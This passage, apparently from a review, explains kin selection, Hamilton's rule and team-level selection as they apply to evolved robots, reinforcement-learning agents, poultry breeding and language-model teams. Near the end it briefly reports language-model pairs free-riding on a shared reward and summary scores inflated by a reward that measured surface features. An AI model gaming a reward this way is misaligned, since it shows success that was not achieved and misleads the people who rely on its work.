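High relatedness does not solve every problem of cooperation. Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, let pairs of robots hunt "hares" and "stags". A hare was worth 50 points, while a stag was worth 500 to each robot if both were present at the capture and nothing otherwise. The robots had already evolved to hunt hares. With random partners, cooperative hunting evolved in one of 30 runs, and in that run stags made up less than 30 per cent of the catch. With clones, stags came to dominate the catch in six of 30 runs.

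The robots have no conflict of interest in this game, since hunting stags together is best for both. Cooperating is still hard because both must choose the same stag and reach it, and a robot that has learned only half of this does worse than one that hunts hares. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a single gene for hunting stags or hares, populations switched to stags in all 30 runs, even without relatedness.

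### Parents that feed their young

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) used no fitness score. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a 100-by-100 grid where plants grew. Agents used up energy, died if they ran out, and could reproduce if they had enough. A newborn appeared beside its parent with slightly altered copies of its weights. Agents did not learn during their lives.

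One available action gave another agent the energy of one plant, but no rule rewarded agents for taking it. The agents could see which of their neighbours were infants and which were their own offspring, but no rule made them treat these neighbours differently. The researchers then made survival harder for infants, for example by reducing the energy they got from each plant. They ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps.

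Feeding became more common where it helped infants more, as measured by how much longer fed infants lived than unfed ones. This benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale). Agents also fed their own offspring more often than one would expect from how often they faced them, and this preference grew with the benefit.

The study supports the direction of Hamilton's rule but does not test its threshold, because the researchers did not set b and c directly. The fed infants may also have differed from the unfed ones in other ways, such as where they were born. Many biologists count care for offspring as part of the parent's own reproductive success, so they would not call it altruism.

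Two further experiments tested how help reached relatives. In one, the researchers hid which infants were an agent's own. In the other, newborns appeared at random places. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit and the amount of feeding, but random birthplaces weakened it more, so staying near one's parents was more important than being recognised by them.

### Rewards that include the payoffs of similar agents

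Rosseau and colleagues built concern for similar agents into the reward. They gave each agent a "genotype", a string of six binary digits, and measured the similarity h of two agents as the fraction of digits that matched. After a round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's reward was

own payoff + h × partner's payoff.

The 64 agents, one for each possible string, were Q-learners, which estimate the reward that each action brings and increasingly choose the better one. Each agent could tell its opponents apart and learn a separate response to each, but could not see their genotypes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above c/b and to defect against the rest. When each agent's reward was only its own payoff, all of them defected.

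The threshold follows from the reward formula, because cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, which changes the agent's reward by hb − c. The experiment shows that the learners find the action with the higher reward, but it is not evidence that selection favours helping relatives, because the agents did not reproduce and their genotypes affected only the reward.

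h also differs from relatedness, r. Two random strings of six binary digits match in half their places on average, so a pair with h = 0.5 is no more alike than a random pair and has a relatedness of zero. In this population, r = 2h − 1. With c/b = 0.4, the reward makes agents cooperate at h = 0.5, although Hamilton's rule predicts no help between unrelated agents.

A second experiment placed the agents in eight communities, each with its own genotype, and had each agent use a single strategy with all its partners. Cooperation was more common when most links stayed within communities and when b was large compared with c. Some cooperation appeared even without the similarity term.

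Engineers can also write a version of Hamilton's rule directly into agents' controllers instead of relying on learning. Butler and Egerstedt (2025) did this in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, using simulated robots that had to reach set destinations. They replaced relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own, a ratio that can exceed 1. When two robots blocked each other, the one with the less important task backed away and took the longer route. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea to robots that accept more risk to protect more critical neighbours.

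| Study | What agents are scored or trained on | Source of likeness | Is helping written in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibel and colleagues | Points the robot itself receives | Clones in the same group | No |
| André and Nolfi | Food the robot itself eats | A clone as partner | No |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | No score; agents survive and reproduce | Offspring inherit weights and start beside their parent | No |
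| Rosseau and colleagues | Own payoff plus a share of the partner's | Genotypes that the researchers assign | Yes, in the reward |
| Butler and Egerstedt | No training; a fixed rule controls the robot | None; task importance replaces it | Yes, in the controller |

### Two copies of one policy

In self-play, the same policy can control both players. Whether the two copies learn to cooperate depends on which payoffs the training method credits to which actions. They can therefore fail to cooperate even when b is greater than c, the condition under which Hamilton's rule favors cooperation between clones (r = 1).

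Suppose that two copies play the prisoner's dilemma once. Copy 1 cooperates with probability p₁ and copy 2 with probability p₂, and each makes its choice independently. Their average payoffs are

- copy 1: bp₂ − cp₁;
- copy 2: bp₁ − cp₂.

Because the copies share one policy, p₁ and p₂ are always the same number, p.

Many reinforcement learning methods credit each copy's action with that copy's own payoff. Copy 1 gets bp − c on average after cooperating and bp after defecting, so cooperating looks worse by c. The slope of copy 1's payoff with respect to p₁ is −c when p₂ is held fixed. Copy 2 contributes another −c, so the shared probability p falls until both copies defect.

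A trainer could instead score each value of p by the average payoff two copies get when they play each other. That payoff is bp − cp, or (b − c)p, which has a slope of b − c. Training now raises p until both copies always cooperate.

The following table shows both calculations for b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.5.

| What the method compares | Average payoffs per copy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| One copy's payoff after cooperating and after defecting | 0.5 and 1.5 | −1 |
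| Both copies at p = 0.6 and both at p = 0.4 | 1.2 and 0.8 | (1.2 − 0.8)/0.2 = +2 |

The two slopes differ by b, the benefit copy 2 receives when copy 1 cooperates. The first method includes this benefit in copy 2's payoff, but copy 2 receives it whether it cooperates or defects, so the benefit adds nothing to that method's slope. The second method's slope includes b because raising p makes both copies more likely to cooperate.

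Okasha and Martens draw a similar distinction for organisms. If a single selfish organism becomes an altruist and its partner stays the same, its payoff changes by −c, however high r is (provided that costs and benefits are additive). But selection depends on how altruists fare relative to selfish organisms in the population, where altruists have more altruistic partners. This is why André and Nolfi's robots could evolve to help even though each robot's fitness depended only on its own food. A robot's clone had the same tendency to help, so a more helpful type also received more help.

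Shared weights alone therefore do not produce cooperation. Rosseau and colleagues' agents also played against themselves, and all of them defected when the reward was their own payoff. This result is consistent with the calculation if the two sides chose their actions separately.

The same reasoning applies to other training methods:

- An evolution strategy that gives both players the same perturbation, and scores it by their payoffs, follows the slope b − c. If the players have different, independent perturbations and each is scored by its own payoff, the slope is −c.
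- PBT that scores each agent in games against its own copy favours agents with a higher p. But if the agents also learn from their own payoffs between rounds of copying, that learning pushes p down.
- Reinforcement learning that credits every action with the pair's total payoff gives each copy a slope of b − c, just as PBT favours cooperators when it scores them by the pair's total.

The calculation assumes the game is played once. In repeated play, a copy that remembers the last round can return help or withhold it, so cooperating may raise an agent's own later payoffs.

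It also assumes that the copies choose independently. If they use the same random numbers or respond to the same signal, their actions will be correlated. A copy that cooperates is then more likely to have a cooperating partner. If the correlation is ρ, cooperating changes the copy's average payoff by ρb − c. This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with the correlation between actions in place of r. If the copies always make the same choice, ρ is 1, and even copies that learn from their own payoffs will learn to cooperate.

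Finally, the payoffs must be additive. If two cooperators get an extra benefit D, the slope from a copy's own payoff is −c + Dp, which is positive if D is large enough and the copies already cooperate often.

### When relatives compete for the same places

Helping a relative achieves little if the relative's extra offspring displace other relatives. This matters in most training runs because the population size is fixed, so every new copy overwrites another agent.

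Grafen and Archetti account for the agents that lose their places when another agent benefits. If the recipient has relatedness r to the helper, and the displaced agents have average relatedness rₑ, the benefit b counts as only (r − rₑ)b. Grafen and Archetti call r − rₑ the compensated relatedness. The cost needs the same correction, because the copies that the helper gives up leave room for other agents.

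Take teams of four with a relatedness of 0.5 between teammates, and let each helper pay 1 to give its teammates 3. If the extra copies take places from the whole of a large population, rₑ is about zero and helping has a net effect of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5. Now suppose that each team has a fixed number of places in the next round. The losers are then the helper's own team, including the helper itself, with an average relatedness of (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625. The net effect becomes

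(0.5 − 0.625) × 3 − (1 − 0.625) × 1 = −0.75.

The agents are just as related as before, but selection now opposes helping.

Natural populations usually lie between these extremes. Offspring that stay near their birthplace have relatives as neighbours, which favours altruism, but they also compete with those relatives. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) showed that in a simple model the two effects cancel exactly.

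In Taylor's model, N females breed on each of many patches. An altruist pays c and produces a total benefit b, which all N females on its patch share, including the altruist. A fraction s of the offspring stay on the patch and the rest move far away. They then compete for the N breeding places on whichever patch they are on. For asexual organisms, the effect of altruism is

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R,

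where R is the average relatedness of a mother to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. The last term is the competition. The act adds b − c offspring, of which a fraction s stay and take places from others, and a fraction s of those others were also born there.

Relatedness itself depends on s. Two offspring from the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise, they are related only if both their mothers were born on that patch, which has probability s². This gives

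R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) s²R.

Substituting this into the effect of altruism gives the condition b/N > c, which does not depend on s. This is the same threshold as for teams filled at random, where cooperators spread only if they get back more than they give, and so are not altruists. The table shows the calculation for N = 4, b = 3 and c = 1.

| Offspring that stay | R | Cost | Benefit to relatives | Loss from competition | Net effect |
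|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | −1 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 0.31 | −1 | +0.92 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| 90% | 0.64 | −1 | +1.91 | −1.03 | −0.12 |

Staying at home more than doubles R but never makes altruism pay. It only slows its decline.

Hamilton's rule still works here if one measures relatedness against local competitors instead of the whole population, as *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) showed. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, give a formula for this corrected relatedness,

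(R − aR)/(1 − aR),

where a is the extent to which competition is local, from 0 to 1. In Taylor's model a is s². In the last row of the table it is 0.81, and the corrected relatedness comes to 0.25, the same as when all the offspring leave.

### How to avoid the cancellation

The cancellation depends on the order of events. Taylor found that altruism can spread if offspring help each other just before they disperse, because the benefits then leave the patch with them. Waibel and colleagues' robots similarly helped within their groups but competed with all 1,600 robots to become parents. The football agents trained by PBT also competed across the whole population.

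Kanwal and Gardner found another way to reduce competition between relatives. If individuals are more likely to leave crowded patches, the extra offspring that altruism produces move away. In their model, selection favours this behaviour, and altruism then evolves more easily in populations where individuals move less. A trainer could get a similar effect by sending a successful team's extra copies to other parts of the population.

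Small details of the copying rule can also matter when agents have fixed neighbours and the algorithm replaces one agent at a time. If the algorithm picks a parent by score and then overwrites one of the parent's neighbours at random, the losses from helping a neighbour fall so close by that helping does not spread. If it instead removes an agent at random and lets the neighbours compete to fill the gap, the losses fall further away, and helping can spread if the benefit is large enough. Grafen and Archetti attribute the difference to where the losses fall, not to the order of birth and death itself.

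Groups can cancel out each other's gains in the same way. Akdeniz and van Veelen modelled groups of n individuals arranged in a ring. Defectors reproduced faster within groups, while groups with more cooperators were more likely to produce a copy of the whole group. That copy replaced either a neighbouring group or one chosen from anywhere in the ring. In both cases the ratio b/c had to exceed a threshold, which was proportional to

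- (1 − rₛ)/(1 + (n − 1)rₛ) if groups competed with all others;
- (1 − rₛ)/(1 + (n − 1)rₛ − nr₁) if they competed only with neighbours.

Here rₛ is the relatedness between members of the same group and r₁ that between members of neighbouring groups. The local threshold has another factor that is close to 1 when there are many groups. With n = 10, rₛ = 0.5 and r₁ = 0.3, the denominator falls from 5.5 to 2.5, so the benefit has to be more than twice as large.

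Local competition also raises rₛ, which makes cooperation easier, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that this never fully compensates if there are more than three groups. The difference is largest when individuals sometimes move between groups. It disappears when they almost never move, because nearly every group is then all cooperators or all defectors. It also disappears when they move so often that neighbouring groups are no more alike than distant ones. A trainer who copies whole teams can avoid the problem by choosing the team to overwrite from the entire population rather than from the winner's neighbours.

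## Selecting whole teams

When whole teams are copied, teammates no longer compete with each other for places in the next round, so helping can spread whenever it raises the team's total score.

How strongly helping spreads depends on how alike the teammates are. Agents in a homogeneous team all have the same control rules, while those in a heterogeneous, or mixed, team are no more alike than random members of the population. Suppose helping reduces an agent's own payoff by c and increases its teammates' payoffs by b in total, in teams of n drawn from a large population. The table shows how much better a helpful type of agent scores than an unhelpful one under each way of scoring.

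| | Each agent's own score | Team's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams | −c | (b − c)/n |
| Teams of clones | b − c | b − c |

With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 10, the values in the top row are −1 and +0.2, and both values in the bottom row are +2. The theory therefore predicts that the level of selection makes no difference among clones. It also predicts that in mixed teams helping spreads under team-level selection and otherwise disappears, although team-level selection favours helping only a tenth as strongly in mixed teams as among clones.

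### When agents and teams both compete

Some processes copy agents within teams and also let whole teams replace each other. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) works out how large the benefit of cooperation must be for such a process to favor cooperators. The population has m groups of at most n individuals. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring normally joins the same group. When a group outgrows n, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and a random group is removed to make room. Groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often, although the model gives groups no score of their own.

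If splits are rare, each group has time to become all cooperators or all defectors before the next one. A new cooperator's descendants must therefore succeed twice. They have to take over their own group, where they are at a disadvantage, and then cooperating groups have to take over the population. If w is a small number that sets how strongly payoffs affect reproduction, the chances of success are

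- within the group: (1/n) × [1 − (w/2)(b + (n − 1)c)];
- among the groups: (1/m) × [1 + (w/2)(m − 1)(b − c)].

Without selection the chances would be 1/n and 1/m. Selection favours cooperation if the gain among groups is larger than the loss within the group, which means (m − 1)(b − c) > b + (n − 1)c. This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). When there are many groups, it is close to the rule for which the paper is known:

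b/c > 1 + n/m.

By this rule, b/c must exceed 1.5 for 10 groups of 5, and 26 for 2 groups of 50. The rule is a poor approximation when there are few groups. The exact threshold for 10 groups of 5 is 1.625, and with only two groups no ratio is high enough, because the gain among groups is only b − c and the loss within the group is always larger.

Migration makes cooperation harder because defectors can enter cooperative groups. It adds λ/q to the threshold, where λ is the chance that an offspring moves to another group and q is the chance that a full group splits. If λ and q are equal, the threshold for 10 groups of 5 rises from 1.5 to about 2.5.

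Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection was the right interpretation of their model. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues replied in *Group selection and kin selection* (2007) by deriving the same condition from kin selection theory. Splits and migration are so rare that all members of a group descend from a single ancestor by the time groups compete, which makes relatedness within groups 1. A group that splits can also replace any other group in the population, which prevents competition between relatives from cancelling the benefit.

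The rule applies to a training run that copies strong agents over weak ones inside each team and occasionally copies a whole team over another. Such a run favours cooperation much more with many small teams than with a few large ones. If the trainer copies whole teams but never copies agents within a team, cooperation needs only b > c.

### Hens in shared cages

Poultry breeders faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, and that they peck and cannibalise the others. Breeding from the best layers can therefore lower the total number of eggs.

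*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment with White Leghorn hens that began in 1982. Muir housed each sire's daughters together in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to the cage's results. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1 per cent in an unselected line whose hens each lived alone. The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of this increase came from survival, as the average hen lived for 348 days of the year instead of 169. The rate of laying also rose, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days.

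Selection by group changed the hens quickly, but it is unclear how much of the change came from group scores, because the cagemates were also relatives. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, examined the effect of housing relatives together. They selected quail for weight at 43 days, in cages of 16 that held either one sire's offspring or birds from different families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, which was not clearly different from zero. Mortality in the later rounds was 6.6 per cent in family cages and 8.5 per cent in mixed ones.

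Both lines used the same formula to choose parents, but selection acted at different levels. The formula estimated a bird's breeding value partly from its relatives' weights. In family cages those relatives were also its cagemates, so the estimate included the group's performance. In random cages the formula amounted to individual-level selection. The tenfold difference is therefore a joint effect of relatedness and team-level selection.

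Group selection can work even when group members are not relatives. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments on flour beetles in which group selection raised or lowered population size even though the groups formed at random. Selecting individual beetles for the same trait had no effect.

### Robots in four kinds of team

Two years before their food-sharing test of Hamilton's rule, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) separated the effects of genetic similarity among teammates from those of the level of selection in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*. They evolved teams of ten simulated robots that pushed tokens to a white wall. One robot could push a small token, but a large token needed at least two. A neural network with 32 weights controlled each robot.

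Each population had 100 teams, and each team had ten three-minute trials per generation. The researchers combined two kinds of team with two levels of selection:

- **Clones or mixed teams.** To make a new team of clones, the algorithm combined two parents' genomes, mutated the result and copied it ten times. For a mixed team, it chose new parents for each of the ten robots.
- **Individual or team selection.** Under individual selection, a robot's chance of being a parent was proportional to its own points, whichever team it was on. Under team selection, the algorithm chose parent teams in proportion to their total points. If the team was mixed, it then took a random member.

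The four combinations each faced three tasks, which gave 12 treatments. Each treatment had 20 independent runs of 300 generations.

| Task | Tokens in the arena | Who gets the points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | 6 small | The robot that delivers a token gets 1 |
| Cooperative foraging | 4 large | All ten robots get 1 for each token |
| Altruistic foraging | 6 small and 4 large | As above for each kind of token |

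At the end, the researchers tested the best team from every run another 1,000 times.

| Task | Clones, either level | Mixed, individual selection | Mixed, team selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | Good | Best | Worst |
| Cooperative foraging | Best | Lower | Lower |
| Altruistic foraging | Best; favoured large tokens | Lower; favoured small tokens | Lower; favoured large tokens |

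In teams of clones, the level of selection made no significant difference in any task, as the theory predicts. Clones share one genome, so the algorithm copies the same genome whichever team member it picks. The chance of picking that genome is also the same at both levels. For example, if three clones score 5, 3 and 1, their separate chances of being a parent add up to the chance their team would have with its total of 9 points.

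This equality depends on choosing parents with probability proportional to their points. If the algorithm kept only the highest scorers, individual selection could favour a genome that makes one robot do very well and the others badly. But when Waibel and colleagues repeated the runs with only the best 30 per cent as parents, clones still did equally well under both kinds of selection.

Mixed teams did badly under team selection even in the first task, where no robot needed help, because a robot's selection depended on its teammates' abilities as well as its own. With ten unrelated robots, one robot's ability accounts for only a tenth of the variation in team scores, so each generation of selection has about a tenth of the effect.

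Mixed teams under individual selection succeeded in the first task because their population contained more genomes. A population of 100 mixed teams had 1,000 different genomes, while one of 100 clonal teams had 100. The researchers removed this difference by giving the mixed teams a smaller population and the clones fewer trials. Mixed teams under individual selection then did about as well as clones, but mixed teams under team selection still did worst.

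In the second task, everyone on a team got the same points, so selecting individuals used no more information than selecting teams. The researchers therefore tried giving 5 points to each of the two robots that carried a large token, again with equal numbers of genomes. This helped mixed teams under individual selection, but they still did worse than clones. A robot in a mixed team had to work with nine different partners that changed every generation, whereas a clone only had to work with copies of itself.

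### Why mixed teams left the large tokens

The third task had four large tokens, each worth 10 points to the team, and six small ones, each worth 1. Yet mixed teams under individual selection collected most of the small tokens and few of the large ones.

Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, explain this by the reward a robot gets for its effort. A large token gives the robot that pushes it 1 point, the same as a small token, but is harder to deliver. If two robots take as long to deliver one large token as each would take to deliver two small ones, each would earn more points by delivering small tokens.

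| What the two robots deliver | Points for each of them | Points for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Four small tokens | 2 | 4 |
| One large token | 1 | 10 |

Selection by a robot's own points favours the first choice, while selection by the team's points favours the second. When the team consists of clones, both kinds of selection favour the second choice, because a type that pushes large tokens also receives points from the large tokens its copies push.

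Waibel and colleagues call pushing large tokens altruistic because robots that do it end up with fewer points than teammates that do not. But falling behind teammates matters less than losing the small tokens that the robot could have delivered in the same time. Each robot competed with the whole population of 1,000, and only nine of those were its teammates. If a large token took no longer than a small one, a robot would lose nothing by pushing it, and doing so would not be altruism by West and colleagues' definition.

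A further experiment shows that the way points were shared caused the change in behaviour. For 300 generations, mixed teams under individual selection played the third task with 5 points for each of the two robots that carried a large token, and they collected a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then changed the reward for a large token to 1 point for every team member. The token was still worth 10 points to the team, but by generation 500 the robots had come to prefer small tokens and the teams' scores had fallen. They still delivered some large tokens, probably because their simple networks could not reliably distinguish the two kinds.

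Waibel and colleagues recommend teams of clones when the designer does not know how much cooperation a task needs. They did not test tasks that benefit from specialists, where a team of clones may be at a disadvantage. But genetically identical robots can behave differently if they start in different positions or learn different things.

### Sharing one part of an agent

A team score can also be used to select just one part that teammates share, instead of a whole team of clones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Cleanup and Harvest, the five players in an episode had different policies but shared a reward network. The reward networks formed a separate population, which the algorithm selected according to the group's total points, while it copied policies based on each player's own points.

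Each reward network had only two hidden units and gave less weight to older points. Every episode paired it with different policies, so it could not succeed just by suiting one set of players. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and 500 ran in parallel.

The table compares this method with the alternatives.

| Reward network | How players were grouped | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PBT alone) | At random | 0 points in total | About 400 points |
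| One per agent, copied by own points | At random | No better | Moderately better |
| None | With similarly cooperative agents | No better | No better |
| One per agent, copied by own points | With similarly cooperative agents | Very high | Very high |
| One per group, copied by group total | At random | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, the group gets 400 points if everyone picks apples as fast as possible until none are left. The algorithm grouped Cleanup players by how much they had recently cleaned. In Harvest, it treated players that scored below their group's average as more cooperative. This measure is rough, because an incompetent agent can also score badly.

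The evolved shared networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest the two main weights had opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex rule that kept agents from taking too many apples. Harvest players with a shared network also had more equal scores and tagged each other less than players with individual networks. A variant that used players' expected future points instead of their recent ones gave worse and less stable results, probably because the networks could not predict future points well enough early in training.

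Wang and colleagues point out that their method differs from standard multilevel selection, in which individuals belong to groups that persist for some time. In their method, the policies constantly switched reward networks, and no group of five ever produced a daughter group. In the terms used for classifier systems, the unit under selection was a component. Reward networks competed only with each other, but the algorithm scored them by a whole group's performance.

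The robot experiments suggest that sharing the reward network mattered more than using the group's total. Two tests could check this, but Wang and colleagues ran neither. The first would have all five players share a network, but copy networks based on the points of one random player. The group's total is five times its players' average, so this should favour the same networks, only with more noise. The second would give each player its own network and copy it based on the group's total. The table at the start of this section implies that this should favour helpful networks, but only a fifth as strongly.

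*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) divides agents in a similar way. It simulates groups of moving agents that can gain resources by slowing down to graze or by meeting richer agents. The members of a group share most of their controller, and selection between groups acts on this shared part and on a network that generates mutations. Within a group, agents that keep enough resources reproduce and those that run out die, so the rest of the controller evolves separately in each agent.

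Agents kept using both ways of getting resources, and exchange between agents became more common even though the group score did not reward it. Most of the performance came from the inherited controller, and the learned mutations added a little. As with the shared reward networks, the group score was used to select a part that was identical in every member, so the study does not separate the effect of the score from the effect of members sharing that part.

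### What team selection costs

The most general drawback is that a team score doesn't show how much each agent contributed, and this problem grows with team size. A capture-the-flag agent had one random partner, while a robot in a mixed team of ten had nine teammates. If all teammates vary equally, nine add nine times as much variance to the score as one, and the trainer needs about nine times as many games to judge an agent equally well. Scoring individual contributions solves this if the trainer can measure them, as with the two carriers of a token, but in many tasks that isn't possible.

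A second drawback is that selecting a winning team also selects any free-riders on it. A team with one free-rider may lose to a team with none, but it beats most other teams when free-riders are common.

However, a team can sometimes do better when some of its members are idle. Suppose a task needs three workers out of five and more workers add nothing. A team of three workers and two free-riders then gets the same result as a team of five workers, with less effort. *Beneficial laggards* analyses games of this kind and finds that selection at both levels can lead to a stable mixture of cooperators and free-riders instead of the highest possible number of cooperators. In another two-level model, *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* finds that cheaters can be essential for the long-term survival of cooperators. A trainer who sees free-riders in a successful team should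 therefore check whether the team does better without them before trying to remove them.

Team selection also tests fewer variants. With forty agents in fixed teams of five, the trainer has only eight teams to choose between, and PBT is less reliable with so few candidates. Muir and colleagues warn of a similar problem in animal breeding, where keeping or rejecting whole families leads to inbreeding and to the loss of useful genes by chance. Waibel and colleagues suggest using many clonal teams, which requires more computation.

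Breeders can reduce these costs by mixing the two levels. They rank each animal by

own performance + g × total performance of its groupmates,

where g = 0 is individual-level selection and g = 1 is full group selection. The formula for the quail in family cages worked like an index with g = 0.23. According to Muir and colleagues' calculations, a weight of 0.2 is enough to get nearly the full benefit of group selection when groupmates are at least half-siblings. Unrelated groups need a weight of about 0.8. A small weight on the team's score may therefore be enough for trained agents that are already alike, while the rest of the score still shows which agents are good.

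### Rewarding a team and selecting a team

A designer can use the same mixture as a reward. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Two teams of five heroes fight each other in this game, and copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team. A setting called "team spirit", written τ here, determined how much each hero's reward depended on its teammates:

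reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward.

At τ = 0 each hero learned only from its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five received the same. If helping costs a hero c and gives its teammates b in total, it changes the hero's reward by

−(1 − τ)c + τ(b − c)/5.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is positive when τ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The same calculation with the breeders' formula gives g > c/b, which is 1/3 here. The five heroes would still have needed a shared reward if they had all used one network, because copies that learn only from their own payoffs can still learn to defect.

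OpenAI started with a low value of τ, which gives a hero clear feedback on its own skills, such as fighting, and raised it during training. A high value makes learning noisier because the hero's reward also depends on what its four teammates do. The same credit problem slowed team selection among the mixed robots.

Rewarding a team nevertheless differs from selecting one, because it changes how existing agents behave rather than which agents exist. Suppose a free-rider's team usually wins without its help. Team selection copies the free-rider unchanged, along with its teammates. A team reward gives it the same high score as them, but its learning algorithm compares the results of its own actions. If the team does slightly better when the agent helps, the agent can learn to help more, provided it tries helping often enough for the effect to stand out from the noise.

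Learning and copying can also have opposite effects if a designer rewards agents for the team's result but copies them according to their own points. The policies in Wang and colleagues' shared-network experiment were trained and copied in this way and still cooperated, so learning must have had the stronger effect in that case.

### Language models with a joint reward

Researchers have begun to train teams of language models on a shared reward. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that worked at the same time and received the same score for their combined answer. They note that most earlier methods for training several models together gave each model or role its own reward, which takes careful design and can create conflicting incentives.

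For each task, the two models produce several joint answers. The algorithm scores each answer and subtracts the average:

advantage = score of this joint answer − average score of the group.

The method then makes both models more likely to write what they wrote in the above-average answers and less likely to write what they wrote in the below-average ones. For example, if four joint answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the last answer has an advantage of +3. Both models receive the full +3, even if only one wrote anything good. Over many answers, these errors in assigning credit average out, as they do for agents with changing partners.

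In the main programming experiment, one three-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. The table shows the percentage of tests that their combined programs passed on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems, and on a set that Liu and colleagues compiled from problems that are easier to divide.

| Models | HumanEval | Divisible problems |
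|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| One larger model (7 billion parameters) | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| The larger model after training | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Pair trained on a joint reward | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Trained pair with a chance to correct errors | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Training helped the pair much more than it helped the single model, especially on problems that two programmers could sensibly share. In many of the trained pairs' programs, the helper function solved most of the problem and the main function added a backup in case the helper failed. In others, the main function divided the problem into parts.

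The reward also included a bonus for a main function that made proper use of the helper, so some of this cooperation was directly rewarded. On problems that were hard to divide, a main function could just return the helper's answer. Liu and colleagues treat this as invalid cooperation, and it resembles free-riding, since the second model gets full credit while adding nothing. They made their own set of problems partly to avoid this.

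They also trained pairs to write summaries of different lengths and introductions to scientific papers. Training raised the score for the summaries from 23.2 per cent to 94.5 per cent. However, the reward measured simple features such as length, shared vocabulary and the number of linking words, so a high score does not necessarily mean a good summary. The programming tests are better evidence because they check whether the program works.

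These comparisons don't show how much the joint reward itself contributed. The other pairs were untrained, and the main experiments did not include a pair in which each model learned from a reward for its own part. Such a reward would be hard to design for the helper function, because the tests run only on the finished program.

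## Selecting language-model agents by individual payoff

Most experiments on selection among language-model agents use trained models whose weights stay fixed. Each generation inherits a piece of text or a choice of model from the previous one. These experiments are cheap to run, and their results are easy to inspect because an evolved prompt is in plain English.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gave new agents the strategies of successful predecessors as advice. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) copied system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who copy each other's choice of model and the general attitude they ask it to take. *Moloch's Bargain*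 (El and Zou, 2025) instead changed the models' weights, by training them on the messages that won over an audience.

| Study | What passes on | What decides which version spreads | Where new versions come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies, as advice | The richest half of the agents survive | New agents write their own strategies |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Bankrupt agents make way for copies of profitable ones | A model rewrites the prompt |
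| Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and attitude | Users tend to copy better earners | Occasional random switches |
| El and Zou | Weights | An audience prefers one message to another | Chance differences between messages |

### Selection and other causes of change

A trait can become more common in such a population without any selection:

- **Mutation bias.** The model that writes new versions may tend to change them in one direction, whatever succeeded before.
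- **Reasoning.** An agent that knows the rules can work out a good strategy for itself.
- **Imitation.** An agent may change its behaviour after seeing what another agent did. If agents copy those that earn more, this is a form of selection, because strategies that earn more leave more copies. If they copy whatever they see, it is not.

In the Price equation, mutation bias and reasoning belong to the transmission term. Imitation is harder to classify when the agents are language models. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) ran the same fishing game with simple rule-based agents and with language models. The rule-based agents copied the numerical settings of better earners. The language models only read about their peers' results and decided for themselves what to do, so their version of the game has no strict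 copying.

### Generosity in the donor game

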